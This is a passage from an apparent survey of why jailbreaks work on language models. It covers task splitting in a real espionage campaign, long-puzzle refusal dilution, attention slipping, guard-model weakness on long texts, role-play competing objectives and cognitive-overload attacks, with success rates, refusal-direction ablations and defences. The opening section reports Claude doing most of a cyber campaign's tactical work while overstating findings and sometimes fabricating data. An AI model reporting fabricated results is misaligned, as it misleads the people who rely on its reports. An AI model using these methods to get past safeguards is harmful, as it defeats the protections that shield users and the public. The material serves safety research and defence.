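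The operators' software divided the campaign into technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation and assigned them to several instances of Claude without explaining the wider purpose. The operators also posed as staff of a security firm and described the work as defensive testing. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated data, so the operators had to check its results.

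A case like this can show that a method worked at least once outside a laboratory, against a commercial model with safety training. Anthropic does not report how many tasks Claude refused or how many similar attempts failed, so the case cannot show how often the method works. It also cannot show how much each of the two disguises contributed. Anthropic describes role play as the key to persuading Claude in its full account, but puts the splitting of tasks first in its shorter public summary.

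It is also unclear which step failed. Claude tracked the campaign over several days and kept detailed records of its progress, including the passwords it had stolen, so some instances probably had enough information to work out what was happening. They may have failed to combine that information, or they may have combined it and accepted the story about security testing. Anthropic published no transcripts that would settle the question.

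The company also saw only part of the campaign, the use of Claude, and it caught the group because the activity went on for so long. A smaller or slower operation might have escaped notice. Within a day of the announcement, an SC Media column noted that disclosures of state espionage usually come with statements from government agencies and victims and with independent analysis, which the security community was still waiting for. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reported doubts about how autonomous the operation had been. Those doubts concern Claude's share of the work more than how the operators disguised it.

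Later disclosures add cases but have similar limits. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that every class of cyber attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals, had since adopted the campaign's way of working. Anthropic selected those cases because they were notable or new, and it cautions that they are not typical misuse. A much larger Anthropic analysis covers 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, but it still includes only people whom Anthropic caught.

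### Measuring split tasks

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports a controlled test of how often splitting works. It used 253 harmful tasks for agents in a simulated workplace with databases, file storage and a messaging service. Each of seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, received every task once as a whole and once as a series of subtasks, six on average. The researchers cleared the conversation history between subtasks, as if each request came from a new account. Only the changes the agent had already made to files and databases carried over.

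Six of the models refused between 88% and 96% of the tasks when given them whole. When the researchers split the tasks into steps, those models refused at least one step in only 6% to 17% of the tasks, and their rate of full success rose from at most 3% to between 43% and 68%. The seventh model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused less than a quarter of the whole tasks, and its success rate rose from 16% to 32% when the tasks were split.

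These success rates are more reliable than most in this field because about three-quarters of the checks looked directly for a concrete change, such as a new row in a database. When a model failed to finish a split task, it was usually because it made a mistake in operating the software. Refusals accounted for at most 32% of the failures. The researchers also gave the unsplit tasks to a small Llama model that had been modified not to refuse. It completed none of them, even though it refused nothing, so an attacker would gain little by switching to a weak model that always complies.

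The drop in refusals resembles the one Fu and colleagues found, but it has a different cause. Their models had all the fragments but did not judge the result. The agents in this test had no record of the earlier conversations, and most of the subtasks gave them little reason for suspicion. Three safety classifiers, given each subtask alone, labelled about 97% of the subtasks harmless, so better judgement of single requests would not help much.

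A service can try to detect the pattern by recording each user's requests and judging them together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines attacks in which the subtasks are spread over accounts that the service cannot connect. If harmless users arrive through new accounts that look the same, the service has to treat both groups alike, so blocking more of the attack also blocks more harmless users.

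## Long puzzles, attention and the weakening of refusal

An attacker who uses a long puzzle puts the whole request in one message, unlike one who splits a request to keep its purpose out of each separate message. A customer of the pizza shop might send the assistant a page-long number puzzle whose last step is to describe pizza. The assistant has to work through a lot of arithmetic before it reaches the forbidden subject, but it doesn't have to decode the request or piece it together from clues.

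Zhao and colleagues showed that attacks with roughly this structure worked very well on 2025 reasoning models. They attribute this to refusal dilution, in which harmless reasoning fills the context, attention moves away from the harmful words, and the internal signal that would produce a refusal weakens.

### How attention could dilute a refusal

Each layer of a model runs many attention heads in parallel, and each head divides its own fixed total of attention weight among the earlier tokens.

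Suppose the pizza question takes up 20 tokens of a 200-token message, and an attention head weighs all tokens equally. The question then gets 10% of that head's attention. After the assistant has written 9,800 tokens of puzzle reasoning, the context is 10,000 tokens long and the question's share falls to 0.2%.

The account also assumes that attention to harmful words strengthens the refusal signal, that attention to harmless words weakens it, and that the model refuses only when the signal is above some threshold. If these assumptions hold, enough harmless reasoning will push the signal below the threshold, even though the question is still legible in the context.

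Dilution isn't inevitable, however, because heads do not weigh tokens equally. A head gives each earlier token *t* a score *s*_t and turns the scores into weights:

*α*_t = exp(*s*_t) / Σ_j exp(*s*_j)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the earlier tokens, so it grows with every added token. But a head can offset this by giving some tokens higher scores. If it gave each token of the pizza question about 55 times as much weight as any other token, the question would still get 10% of its attention after the long reasoning. The account therefore depends on how a model's heads behave over long texts, which researchers have to measure.

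### Success rates on four commercial models

The 100 requests in the test came from HarmBench. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues also ran their own implementations of three earlier attacks on reasoning models. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | Mousetrap | H-CoT | AutoRAN | Chain-of-Thought Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44% | 60% | 69% | 99% |
| o4 Mini | 25% | 65% | 47% | 94% |
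| Grok 3 Mini | 60% | 66% | 61% | 100% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 22% | 11% | 5% | 94% |

The difference is largest for Claude 4 Sonnet, which had resisted the earlier attacks well. The long puzzles also succeeded on every request to four other reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and Seed 1.6 Thinking.

A few features of the test make the exact figures less certain. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each attempt had succeeded, although it was also one of the targets. The researchers do not report how often the four commercial models complied when given the same requests directly, though the 5% in the last row suggests that Claude 4 Sonnet, at least, would have refused most of them. The attack also revises its prompts in response to the model's replies, so the rates reflect a persistent attacker and are higher than a single long puzzle would achieve.

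### Finding the refusal signal in Qwen3-14B

Outsiders cannot read the activations of commercial models, so Zhao and colleagues looked for the mechanism in Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model with 40 layers. They computed candidate refusal directions at many layers and token positions by subtracting average activations, as earlier work had done with chat models, and kept the direction whose removal reduced refusal most. That direction came from layer 25, at the fourth token from the end.

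To find out whether refusal depends on this direction, they intervened on it in both ways. Removing it means subtracting from each activation *h* whatever part of it points along the direction. If *v* is the direction scaled to length one, the new activation is

*h′* = *h* − ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ *v*

where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the projection of *h* on *v*, a single number for how far *h* points that way. With the direction removed, the model's compliance with harmful requests from JailbreakBench rose from 11% to 91%. Adding the direction to the activations for ordinary, harmless instructions had the opposite effect, and compliance fell from 94% to 1%.

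These are large effects, and they show that the direction helps to cause refusal and does not merely accompany it. That makes it a reasonable thing to measure, even if it turns out to be only one of several refusal directions. The measure that the researchers went on to use, which they call the refusal component, is the projection at the last token of the text:

*R* = ⟨*h*_last, *v*⟩

A high value means that the model's state at that point resembles its state when it is about to refuse.

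### The signal as the reasoning grows

The next experiment varied only the amount of reasoning. Zhao and colleagues placed the same puzzle before harmless requests, plainly harmful requests, and harmful requests inside a DAN-style role play. They took a chain of thought of about 47,000 tokens on the puzzle and cut tokens from its middle to make versions of about 1,000, 3,000, 11,000, 21,000 and 31,000 tokens. Then they measured *R* at the end of each version.

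*R* stayed near zero in the early layers for all requests and became pronounced only after about layer 15. In the late layers, it fell for both kinds of harmful request as the reasoning grew longer, but hardly changed for harmless ones. If all activations generally faded in long texts, the harmless requests would probably have been affected too. A second open model, GPT-OSS-20B, showed the same decline less clearly, in tests that limited memory had kept to 8,000 tokens.

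This is better evidence for dilution than the success rates are, since the request and the puzzle stay fixed. But it is limited by where *R* is measured. In the published algorithm, the text ends with the puzzle reasoning and leaves out the later part of the chain of thought, where the model analyses the request itself. In the middle of a number puzzle, *R* might be low because the current tokens concern numbers, and it could still recover once the model starts reasoning about the request.

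The researchers also report the projection at each length, but not whether the model refused. The experiment therefore shows the signal weakening but does not locate the threshold below which, according to the account, refusal fails.

### Where the attention goes

To connect the weaker signal with attention, Zhao and colleagues measured how the last token of the response distributes its attention over the original prompt. For each head they calculated

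attention ratio = Σ_{t in H} *α*_t / Σ_{t in P} *α*_t

where *H* is the set of tokens in the harmful request and *P* the set of tokens in the puzzle. On average the ratio fell from 0.190 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 with 4,000, a drop of about a sixth. The decline was strongest in the middle and later layers. The experiment stopped at 4,000 tokens, so it covers only a small part of the range over which the refusal signal declined.

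The ratio also measures something narrower than the name "dilution" suggests. Both of its sums cover only the prompt, not the chain of thought. Extra reasoning enlarges the denominator in the formula for *α*_t, but that denominator is the same for every token and cancels out of the ratio. If the reasoning did nothing else, the request and the puzzle would lose attention in the same proportion and the ratio would not change. Its fall means that the scores themselves shifted in favor of the puzzle's text relative to the request. In the shop example, the assistant gives relatively more weight to the numbers in the prompt and less to the pizza question.

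Attention maps of ten attacks on the same model provide evidence that the reasoning also draws attention away from the request. At the first token of the harmful answer, most of the attention went to the harmless reasoning and little to the harmful instruction. But the maps include no failed attacks for comparison, and a model that refuses after a long chain of thought might distribute its attention in much the same way.

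### Switching off attention heads

To find the heads responsible, the researchers picked out those in layers 15 to 35 of Qwen3-14B whose attention ratio fell most consistently as the reasoning grew longer. They switched some of these off and measured the refusal component again. For comparison, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads.

The selected heads mattered more than the random ones, and among the selected heads, those in layers 15 to 23 mattered more than the deeper ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the attack undermines a specific group of safety-critical heads. In the paper's text they put the number of selected heads at 60, but in the captions to the results they describe removing six. They show the size of the effect only in graphs.

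The comparison with random heads is a good control and supports the claim that the selected heads help carry the refusal signal, but it does not establish that long reasoning defeats refusal *through* those heads. If a few heads carry information about the pizza question to the place where the assistant settles on an answer, switching them off would weaken refusal after a short puzzle as well as a long one. A more direct test would keep the reasoning long, increase these heads' attention to the request, and check whether the model refuses again. The experiment measured its outcome as the projection *R*, so it also does not show that switching off these heads makes the model comply.

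### From the measurements to the attack

The internal evidence comes from Qwen3-14B and, in part, GPT-OSS-20B. The success rates of 94% to 100% are for four commercial models whose activations nobody outside the companies has examined. The mechanism may well be similar in the commercial models, since they also use attention and are trained to reason at length, but this is an assumption.

A larger difficulty is that the attack makes the reasoning long, disguises the request as part of the puzzle, and tries again with a revised prompt when the model refuses. Any of these could raise the success rate on its own. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita found that disguise alone can have a large effect when they rewrote requests as mathematical problems without a long puzzle in front. But the experiment on the refusal signal used requests that were either plain or inside a standard role play, so it leaves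 out the disguise that the real attack relies on.

A researcher could separate these causes by giving the commercial models the same disguised requests after easy and after hard puzzles, with the same number of attempts for each. Zhao and colleagues did not run this comparison, and their tests of reasoning length and effort had mixed results. Refusal dilution is a plausible partial explanation for their success rates, but its share of the effect is unknown.

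Before publishing, the researchers reported the weakness to developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. They suggest that a defence might monitor the refusal signal across layers or force the model to keep attending to harmful passages however long it reasons. They did not build one, though others had already tried something similar.

### Attention slipping in earlier chat models

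Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, studied four chat models from 2023 and 2024: Gemma2-9B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. None of them is a reasoning model, and most of the attacks were not cover tasks, so the results are historical background and only indirect evidence about long puzzles. They do show that attention to the harmful request falls during several quite different jailbreaks.

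The researchers compared the attention that a harmful request gets with the attack's text around it and without that text:

attention rate = attention to the request during the attack / attention to the request alone

A rate of 1 means that the surrounding text takes nothing away. In one experiment, a search program gradually improved an adversarial string of 60 tokens placed after the request. For Gemma2-9B, the median rate across all heads fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 at the end. The string's content changed during the search but its length did not, so added length cannot explain the drop.

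The researchers also studied two other kinds of attack, one that wraps the request in instructions and one that puts a series of example conversations before it. They took successful prompts and replaced more and more of the surrounding text with the letter x. The more of the original text remained, the more often the attack succeeded and the less attention the request received. They call this pattern attention slipping.

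Their remedy, attention sharpening, divides every attention score by a temperature *T* smaller than 1 before turning the scores into weights:

*α′*_t ∝ exp(*s*_t / *T*)

Large weights then grow at the expense of small ones, while the prompt's total stays the same. If the pizza question receives 60% of a head's attention and the surrounding text 40%, a temperature of 0.5 changes the split to about 69% and 31%. If the surrounding text starts with the 60% instead, sharpening takes attention away from the question.

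Hu and colleagues tested sharpening on prompts that had all succeeded against the undefended models. With the defence, an average of 51% still succeeded, but the rate varied widely between models, from 28% on Gemma2-9B to 75% on Mistral-7B. Sharpening had little effect on answers to 805 harmless instructions. A judge preferred the defended models' answers to those of an older model 81% of the time, compared with 83% without the defence. SmoothLLM, an existing defence that makes random changes to the prompt, reduced the attack success rate further, to 29%, but also lowered the share of preferred answers to 66%.

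An attacker who knows about a defence can adapt to it, so the researchers also ran the search for adversarial strings against the sharpened models. The search succeeded on 42% of requests with no defence and on 23% at the strongest setting. They did not adapt the other attacks to the defence.

The success of sharpening does not prove that attention slipping causes jailbreaks. The researchers point out that sharpening could work in two opposite ways. It may concentrate attention on the harmful request, so that the model refuses, or on the attacker's surrounding text, so that the model misses the harmful request and no longer carries it out. Either would lower the attack's success rate, but the attention account predicts only the first.

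### Harmful words in the prompt and in the reasoning

In a chat model, the harmful words are mostly in the prompt. A reasoning model may repeat them in its chain of thought, so it can attend to them there too. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, measured attention to the harmful words in each place separately. They sent 100 jailbreak prompts of common kinds to Qwen3-8B and checked the results by hand. The model complied with 42 and refused 58.

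For each attempt, the researchers calculated the share of attention on the prompt that went to harmful words, and the same share for the chain of thought, averaging over all layers, all heads and nearly all the tokens of the answer. In successful attacks, harmful words in the prompt tended to get a smaller share than in failed ones, as the attention account predicts, but harmful words in the reasoning tended to get a larger one. In one published pair of examples, harmful words got 4.3% of the attention on the prompt and 0.7% of the attention on the reasoning in the failed attack, compared with 2.7% and 6.8% in the successful one.

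The second half of this result fits better with a model that stops attending to whether the request is acceptable but keeps working with its content, like the assistant that recovers the word "pizza" and treats it as part of the job. Simply losing sight of the harmful subject cannot explain it, because the successful answers drew on reasoning that dealt with the subject openly.

At least part of the correlation could also be a result of compliance rather than a cause of it. The researchers measured attention from the tokens of the answer, when the model had already refused or complied. An answer that describes pizza has to draw on whatever the reasoning contains about pizza, while a refusal needs little of it. Measuring attention just before the answer begins would be more informative.

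### When extra text does not weaken refusal

If harmless text dilutes refusal just by taking up most of the context, any long and irrelevant passage should help an attacker. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested something very close to this in *Lost in the Noise*, a study of how irrelevant material affects reasoning models. They took harmful requests from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, applied two established jailbreak methods, and added either random documents or random chat histories. The table gives the average share of requests that each model refused.

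| Model | Nothing added | Random documents | Random chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 82.3% | 75.9% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 38.7% | 37.6% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.1% | 49.0% | 43.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.0% | 43.0% | 57.5% |

In five of the eight comparisons, the added text raised the refusal rate. The change was largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which refused 15 percentage points more often when random chats accompanied the request. Gemini 2.5 Pro, on which the long puzzles reached a 99% success rate, refused more often with either kind of addition. Only gpt-oss-120b behaved as a simple version of dilution predicts, and its refusal rate fell modestly.

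To check whether the higher refusal rate came from noise making models refuse everything more readily, Lee and colleagues tested harmless questions that sound dangerous. Models refused these less often with the noise, or about as often as without it. Lee and colleagues suggest that unrelated text makes the signs of a jailbreak stand out more, but they did not test this. Or the noise may dilute the attacker's framing along with the harmful request. A persuasive story about why the assistant should describe pizza may be less persuasive among a hundred unrelated documents.

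Fu and colleagues' results on long texts suggest the same, since even 64,000 tokens of book text hardly lowered the share of safe responses to openly stated requests.

These findings rule out the simplest version of the account, in which only the amount of harmless text matters. They are compatible with a narrower version. A model can largely ignore a random document, but it has to work through a puzzle, writing reasoning that it must then use for the next step. *Lost in the Noise* gives this some support. On ordinary questions, longer distractors did not make the models write more, but distractors that resembled the question made them reason for longer and get more answers wrong. In a test with simple arithmetic problems, Qwen3-4B also paid more attention to the irrelevant sentences when it answered wrongly. The text's relevance to the task may therefore matter more than its length. No one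 has yet tested this directly by comparing a puzzle that the model must solve with the same puzzle as background text.

### How an average hides a harmful part

Dilution can also affect the filters that screen prompts. In this case the arithmetic needs no theory of attention. Suppose a filter gives each part of a message a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be harmful. The request to describe pizza scores 0.9, and four harmless chores, such as translating a sentence, score 0.05 each. The average is

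(0.9 + 4 × 0.05) / 5 = 0.22

A filter that blocks anything scoring above 0.5 would block the pizza request if it were sent alone. It would let the five-part message through if it used the average score, but would block it if it used the highest score, which is still 0.9.

Tian and Tandon (2026), in *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks*, derive the average from a model of what a filter can infer. A message contains *k* tasks, and *ε*_i is the probability that task *i* is harmful. If each task is equally likely to be the one that the sender really wants, the probability of a harmful purpose is

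*r* = (*ε*_1 + *ε*_2 + … + *ε*_k) / *k*

The result depends on the assumption that all the tasks are equally likely. There is no reason to build that assumption into a filter designed for attackers who surround one harmful request with harmless ones. Tian and Tandon describe their model as intentionally simple, and real classifiers process the message as a whole without averaging over its parts.

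Llama Guard 3 scored each part separately. One target request scored 0.9975 by itself. Averaging its score with that of one harmless task gave 0.4988, and with those of three gave 0.2499. These averages do not show how Llama Guard would rate the finished message, because joining the tasks into one text can make the purpose easier or harder to recognise.

Tian and Tandon sent 100 harmful requests to small open models, first alone and then combined with one to five harmless tasks. Qwen3-4B complied with 3% of the requests when they were sent alone, and with 96% at least once across all the combinations. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a version of the same model with different training, reached 73% across the combinations. These rates overstate the method's effect because each request got one attempt alone and a hundred in combination. Even a small chance of success per attempt would add up to a high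 total over that many attempts.

Adding tasks also created a problem for the attacker, since responses to larger bundles tended to leave out the target request. The researchers scored how fully each response carried out the original request and compared the average with the model's score on plain requests. With six tasks in the bundle, Qwen3-8B kept 53% of its original score and Mistral-7B kept 26%. The largest drop came with the first added task. The average includes refusals, so it does not isolate the quality of the successful answers.

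Part of the loss probably occurs before the model answers, because a specific request can become vague when a writer works several tasks into one natural-sounding message. For example, someone who wanted a description of pizza may end up asking for remarks on Italian food and getting only those. The harmless tasks make the forbidden request harder to notice, but they can also make it less specific.

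### Guard models and long texts

Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, measured dilution directly in guard models, which are safety classifiers such as Llama Guard 3. Developers train and test these models almost entirely on short texts. The researchers placed short unsafe passages among harmless paragraphs from Wikipedia. As the total length grew from about 250 words to about 32,000, the average share of unsafe texts caught by 13 guard models fell from 76% to 25%. Two of the models were run at the stricter of their two settings.

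A guard model might do badly on long texts because the unsafe part is a small fraction of them, or simply because they are long. To separate these causes, the researchers also tested long texts consisting of the unsafe passage repeated over and over. Detection in these texts fell only from 85% to 68%, so length alone reduces detection somewhat, but dilution reduces it much more. The experiments with long puzzles lack this control.

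The guard models differed widely in how much their detection fell as texts got longer. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B caught 84% of unsafe passages in the shortest texts and 69% in the longest. Llama Guard 3 fell from 66% to 15%, and WildGuard from 86% to almost zero. WildGuard's drop was partly due to invalid output, since about 40% of its responses to the longest texts were not valid verdicts. Detection also fell in six guard models when the filler was conversation, program code or Chinese text instead of Wikipedia text.

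In those six guard models, attention to the unsafe passage at the token where the model decides was three to five times lower in the longest texts than in the shortest. As attention fell, the gap between the model's scores for "unsafe" and "safe" narrowed. Neither change appeared when the unsafe passage filled the whole text. Attention, score and verdict were still linked after the researchers controlled for length.

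They then tried to raise detection, which the experiments on Qwen3-14B had not done. When they hid the filler and left only the unsafe passage visible, detection rose from 48% to 70%. When they instead kept only an equal amount of random filler, it fell to 24%, so shortening the text helped only if the unsafe passage remained. They also kept the full text and increased the attention to the unsafe passage in a small set of heads that usually pick out such passages. Multiplying that attention by eight raised detection by 6.4 percentage points, while the same change to randomly chosen heads had no effect.

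That last result is causal evidence that lost attention contributes to missed detections. But the gain is small compared with the 22 points from removing the filler, so attention in those few heads explains only part of the failure. Unlike a typical guard model, which reads the text once and gives a verdict, a reasoning model can also restate the request in its chain of thought just before it answers. This puts the harmful words close to the answer again, however long the puzzle was.

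Chen and colleagues tested two fixes that require no further training. The first splits a long text into segments of 64 to 512 words, checks each separately, and rejects the whole text if any segment looks unsafe, in effect judging the text by its highest score instead of its average. The second sharpens attention as Hu and colleagues did, but only in the attention heads that pick out unsafe passages. Both fixes adjust their settings to the length of the text. Across five sets of long texts, splitting raised the six guard models' average score by 22 percentage points, and sharpening raised it by 13. Guard models that already handled long texts well gained almost nothing from either fix.

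Cutting takes more computation than sharpening, and each additional segment adds another chance of a false alarm. It also works only if at least one segment looks unsafe by itself. A filter that checked each paragraph of a long document separately for references to pizza would catch the word "pizza", but it would miss hints about dough, tomatoes and a hot oven if each were in a different paragraph.

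## Role tasks and the conflict between doing the task and refusing

The customer who asks the shop's assistant to play a Neapolitan cook reading out the day's menu doesn't hide the request, and the message is too short to dilute it. If the assistant reads out the menu anyway, the most likely reason is that its training to do what customers ask outweighed its training to refuse. Wei and colleagues called this competing objectives.

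### Competing objectives

A model is trained to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and for most prompts these goals do not conflict. Wei and colleagues argued that a jailbreak can create a conflict by making refusal go against the first two goals. An assistant that declines to read the menu disobeys a harmless-looking instruction to stay in character. Declining is also an unlikely continuation of the text, since cooks in stories rarely refuse to read a menu.

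They traced the conflict to the quantity that training maximises. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose method GPT-4 built on, it has roughly this form:

reward − *β* × (drift from the original model) + *γ* × (success at predicting pretraining text)

The weights *β* and *γ* set how much the last two terms count. The reward can favour refusal, but the other terms keep the model close to what it learned before its safety training. Training a larger model on the same formula involves the same trade-off, so Wei and colleagues did not expect scale to remove the problem. They suggested that developers might have to bring human values into pretraining.

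Their evidence came from small changes to attacks on 2023 models. One attack told GPT-4 to open its reply with cheerful agreement, and it succeeded on seven of 32 requests (22%). With a neutral greeting as the opening, it succeeded on two (6%), close to the one success (3%) for plain requests. These counts are small, so the comparison is suggestive at best. A second attack banned the usual phrases of a refusal and succeeded 25% of the time on GPT-4 and 16% on Claude v1.3. When the researchers reversed the rules to encourage apologies, neither model complied with any request.

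Wei and colleagues proposed that the model first writes the cheerful opening because the instruction looks harmless, then goes on to answer the request because refusals seldom follow such openings in pretraining text. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested the second step by placing an agreeable opening in the model's reply. This cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. When Kwon then blocked the early part of the reply from attending to the opening, refusals rose to 24%. When the same amount of attention to other text was blocked instead, the refusal rate was 1%.

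The same intervention on the base model cut the share of replies with harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. The base model had no safety training, and so no trained refusal for the opening to suppress. Most of the opening's effect therefore seems to come from ordinary text prediction, as Wei and colleagues had guessed. A 7-billion-parameter base model gave similar results, but nobody has repeated the test on a large commercial model.

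### Roles and answer formats

Role plays such as DAN give the model long instructions for playing a character and a fixed way to start each reply, so they draw on both instruction following and text prediction. In the 2023 tests, a role play from a public jailbreak site worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4 and none to Claude v1.3. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude against harmful role play, and Claude refused even a harmless request made inside these prompts. Other attacks still worked on Claude, so the training had not resolved the underlying conflict between doing the task and refusing.

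Safety training can also make models worse at playing a role. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested how faithfully models portray characters of different moral types and found that they played villains less faithfully than benevolent characters. They had the most trouble portraying deceit, manipulation and selfishness, which the paper attributes to a conflict with safety training.

A required answer format can create the same conflict without a character. Suppose a customer asks which of two pizzas has mozzarella and tells the assistant to reply only with A or B. A refusal would break the format. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) tested this effect with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. In a Llama model, the instruction to answer with a single letter lowered a proxy for the probability of refusal from about 0.5 to 0.05. The instruction worked equally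 well in the system prompt and in the user's message.

The researchers then switched off the attention heads that push the model towards an answer letter, and the signs of refusal returned. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers changed little. This is unusually direct evidence for competing objectives, because weakening the model's tendency to do the task was enough to bring refusal back. The effect was smaller in Qwen3-8B, where the answer letter was harder to suppress. The proxy also covers only the start of a reply, and choosing a letter gives an attacker far less than a page of instructions would.

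### Taking a role play apart

Chowdhury and colleagues asked which parts of a role play overcome refusal. They wrote four settings, including a military briefing and a historical case study, and divided each into three components:

- the persona, which tells the model who it is
- the scenario, which presents the request as part of a story
- the closing instructions, which set the task, the rules and the form of the answer

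They tested all eight combinations, from the bare request to the full role play, without changing the request's wording. Each harmful request also had a harmless counterpart on the same topic. The table gives averages for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, three chat models from 2024, on 457 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. The remaining replies neither refused nor gave useful help with the harmful request.

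| Components around the request | Complied | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 78% |
| Persona | 18% | 73% |
| Scenario | 19% | 64% |
| Closing instructions | 26% | 65% |
| Persona and scenario | 51% | 24% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 51% | 40% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 66% | 24% |
| All three | 80% | 4% |

A persona alone had little effect: adding the scenario to a bare request raised the compliance rate by 5 percentage points, but adding it to a request that already had the closing instructions raised the rate by 39 points. If this pattern holds, telling the shop's assistant that it is a cook would matter much less than also giving it a menu to read. Competing objectives would explain this, because when the character has a task, refusing also means leaving that task unfinished.

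The size of the combined effect is less certain. The judge model marked about 16% of its verdicts as uncertain, a figure that includes a fourth model, Qwen3-14B. At worst, errors in these verdicts could erase the extra effect of combining the scenario and the instructions, but adding either one to the other would still raise compliance substantially.

### Recognising harm without refusing

To find out whether role play hides the harm from the model, Chowdhury and colleagues compared activations for harmful and harmless requests. Let *r* be the average difference between the two when the requests are plain, and *δ* the same difference inside a role play. Their score is

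*ρ* = ⟨*δ*, *r*⟩ / ‖*r*‖²

A score of 1 means the role play leaves the difference at full strength along its original direction, and 0 means none of it remains in that direction. The score was calculated at the words of the request and again at the tokens that introduce the model's reply.

In the late layers of the three 2024 models, when role plays on AdvBench succeeded, the score was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the reply. When the model refused despite the role play, the score at the start of the reply was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30. Chowdhury and colleagues call this drop between the request and the reply safety-relay attenuation.

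Some of the difference between the two positions is unavoidable, because attention draws only on earlier tokens and the closing instructions come after the request. Comparing successful and failed role plays is more informative because it holds the position constant.

Interventions gave stronger evidence. When the researchers added the missing difference back at the start of the reply, refusals reached 100% in some settings. Removing the corresponding part of the activations on plain requests stopped up to 96.8% of refusals. Both figures are the best results from a search over many layers and intervention strengths, measured on the same requests used to compute the differences.

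They checked parts of Llama-3.1-8B more carefully, using settings fixed in advance and a separate group of 258 requests. They ran each request with and without the scenario, then copied the outputs of selected attention heads from the run without it into the run with it. Replacing the outputs of three heads in one layer reduced harmful compliance by 56 percentage points. For the closing instructions, the most influential part was an earlier layer's feed-forward module, which processes each token separately. Replacing its output reduced compliance by 33 percentage points. Replacing the outputs of randomly chosen groups of heads had no comparable effect.

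It is still unclear what these parts compute. The researchers suspected that the three heads respond to the difference between carrying out an activity and analysing it, but the effect changed with the wording of the instructions. They also found no clear chain of influence from one selected part to the next.

The results don't supply a ready defence either. Shifting activations away from the scenario raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 87 percentage points for Gemma-2-9B and 34 points for Llama-3.1-8B. The harmless comparisons are also flawed. In one role play without the persona, the judge labelled 31% of Llama's replies to harmless requests as harmful help. The story may have led the model to produce harmful material unprompted, or the judge may have mistaken the story's language for actual harmful help.

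Qwen3-14B remained vulnerable with its reasoning mode on. Under the full role plays, it complied with 91% of AdvBench requests, compared with 97% with reasoning off. The internal measurements in reasoning mode come from just before the chain of thought, so they do not show whether the model detected the harm while reasoning.

### The cognitive-overload account

A rival explanation, drawn from psychology, is that the task overloads the model. People hold the information they are using in a small store called working memory. According to cognitive load theory, they perform worse when a task demands more working memory than they have. Upadhayay, Behzadan and Karbasi (2024) proposed in *Cognitive Overload Attack* that language models have a similar limit. On their account, safety checks and the task draw on the same limited memory, leaving too little for the checks. An overloaded model would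 lack the means to check the request at all, whereas competing objectives involve a conflict over what to do.

The researchers adapted a psychology method in which people do two tasks at once and the experimenter observes how performance on the second task suffers. The model first did irrelevant work, such as writing out numbers in words, and then answered a question disguised with extra characters. As the researchers added more irrelevant tasks, the models' answers to 100 harmless questions got worse. The code they wrote to draw owls and unicorns also got worse, until some of it no longer ran.

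Next they replaced the harmless question with a harmful one. Across six models from 2023 and 2024, the attack eventually succeeded on 75% to 100% of 232 requests. The paper presents this as success rising with load, but the procedure guarantees a rise because it started at the lowest load, moved to a higher one only if the attack failed, and added each new success to the total. Of the 232 successes against Claude 3 Opus, 213 came at the lowest load, as did 140 of the 207 against GPT-4 Turbo.

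A second set of 100 requests fits the account better. GPT-4 resisted all of them at the two lowest loads, and 42 attacks succeeded at the third. However, each new level also changed the mix of tasks and allowed further attempts. The attack results don't include the same disguised requests without extra work, which would have been a useful comparison. Claude 3.5 Sonnet withstood all six levels, and the attack reached a 53% success rate on it only after the researchers changed both the tasks and the disguise by trial and error.

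It is also odd, on this account, that a model too overloaded to refuse in one short sentence can still decode the request and write a harmful answer that may take a page. Upadhayay and colleagues reply that falling back on pretraining takes less effort than applying safety rules, but they did not measure effort.

Other papers build on the same idea. *GAMBIT* (2026), which hides requests in puzzles made of images, writes it as an equation:

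*R*_safety = *R*_total − *R*_task

Safety then fails when *R*_safety drops below a threshold. The paper assumes this budget to interpret its results and measures none of the three quantities. *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (2026) suggests that deciphering a degraded image crowds out the safety judgement, and proposes having the model transcribe the text before checking it. This fix could work even without a shortage of resources, because it gives the model a readable request to judge.

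*Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) comes closer to a controlled test. It compared short prompts that had one goal with long prompts that had several parts and redundant detail. Refusals fell from 22% to 4% in a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and from 29% to under 1% in a 32-billion-parameter version. But the two kinds of prompt differed in length, number of tasks and amount of irrelevant text, so the same drop would be expected under either dilution or competition. Both models also refused fewer than a third of requests even with the short prompts.

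### Is working memory more than an analogy?

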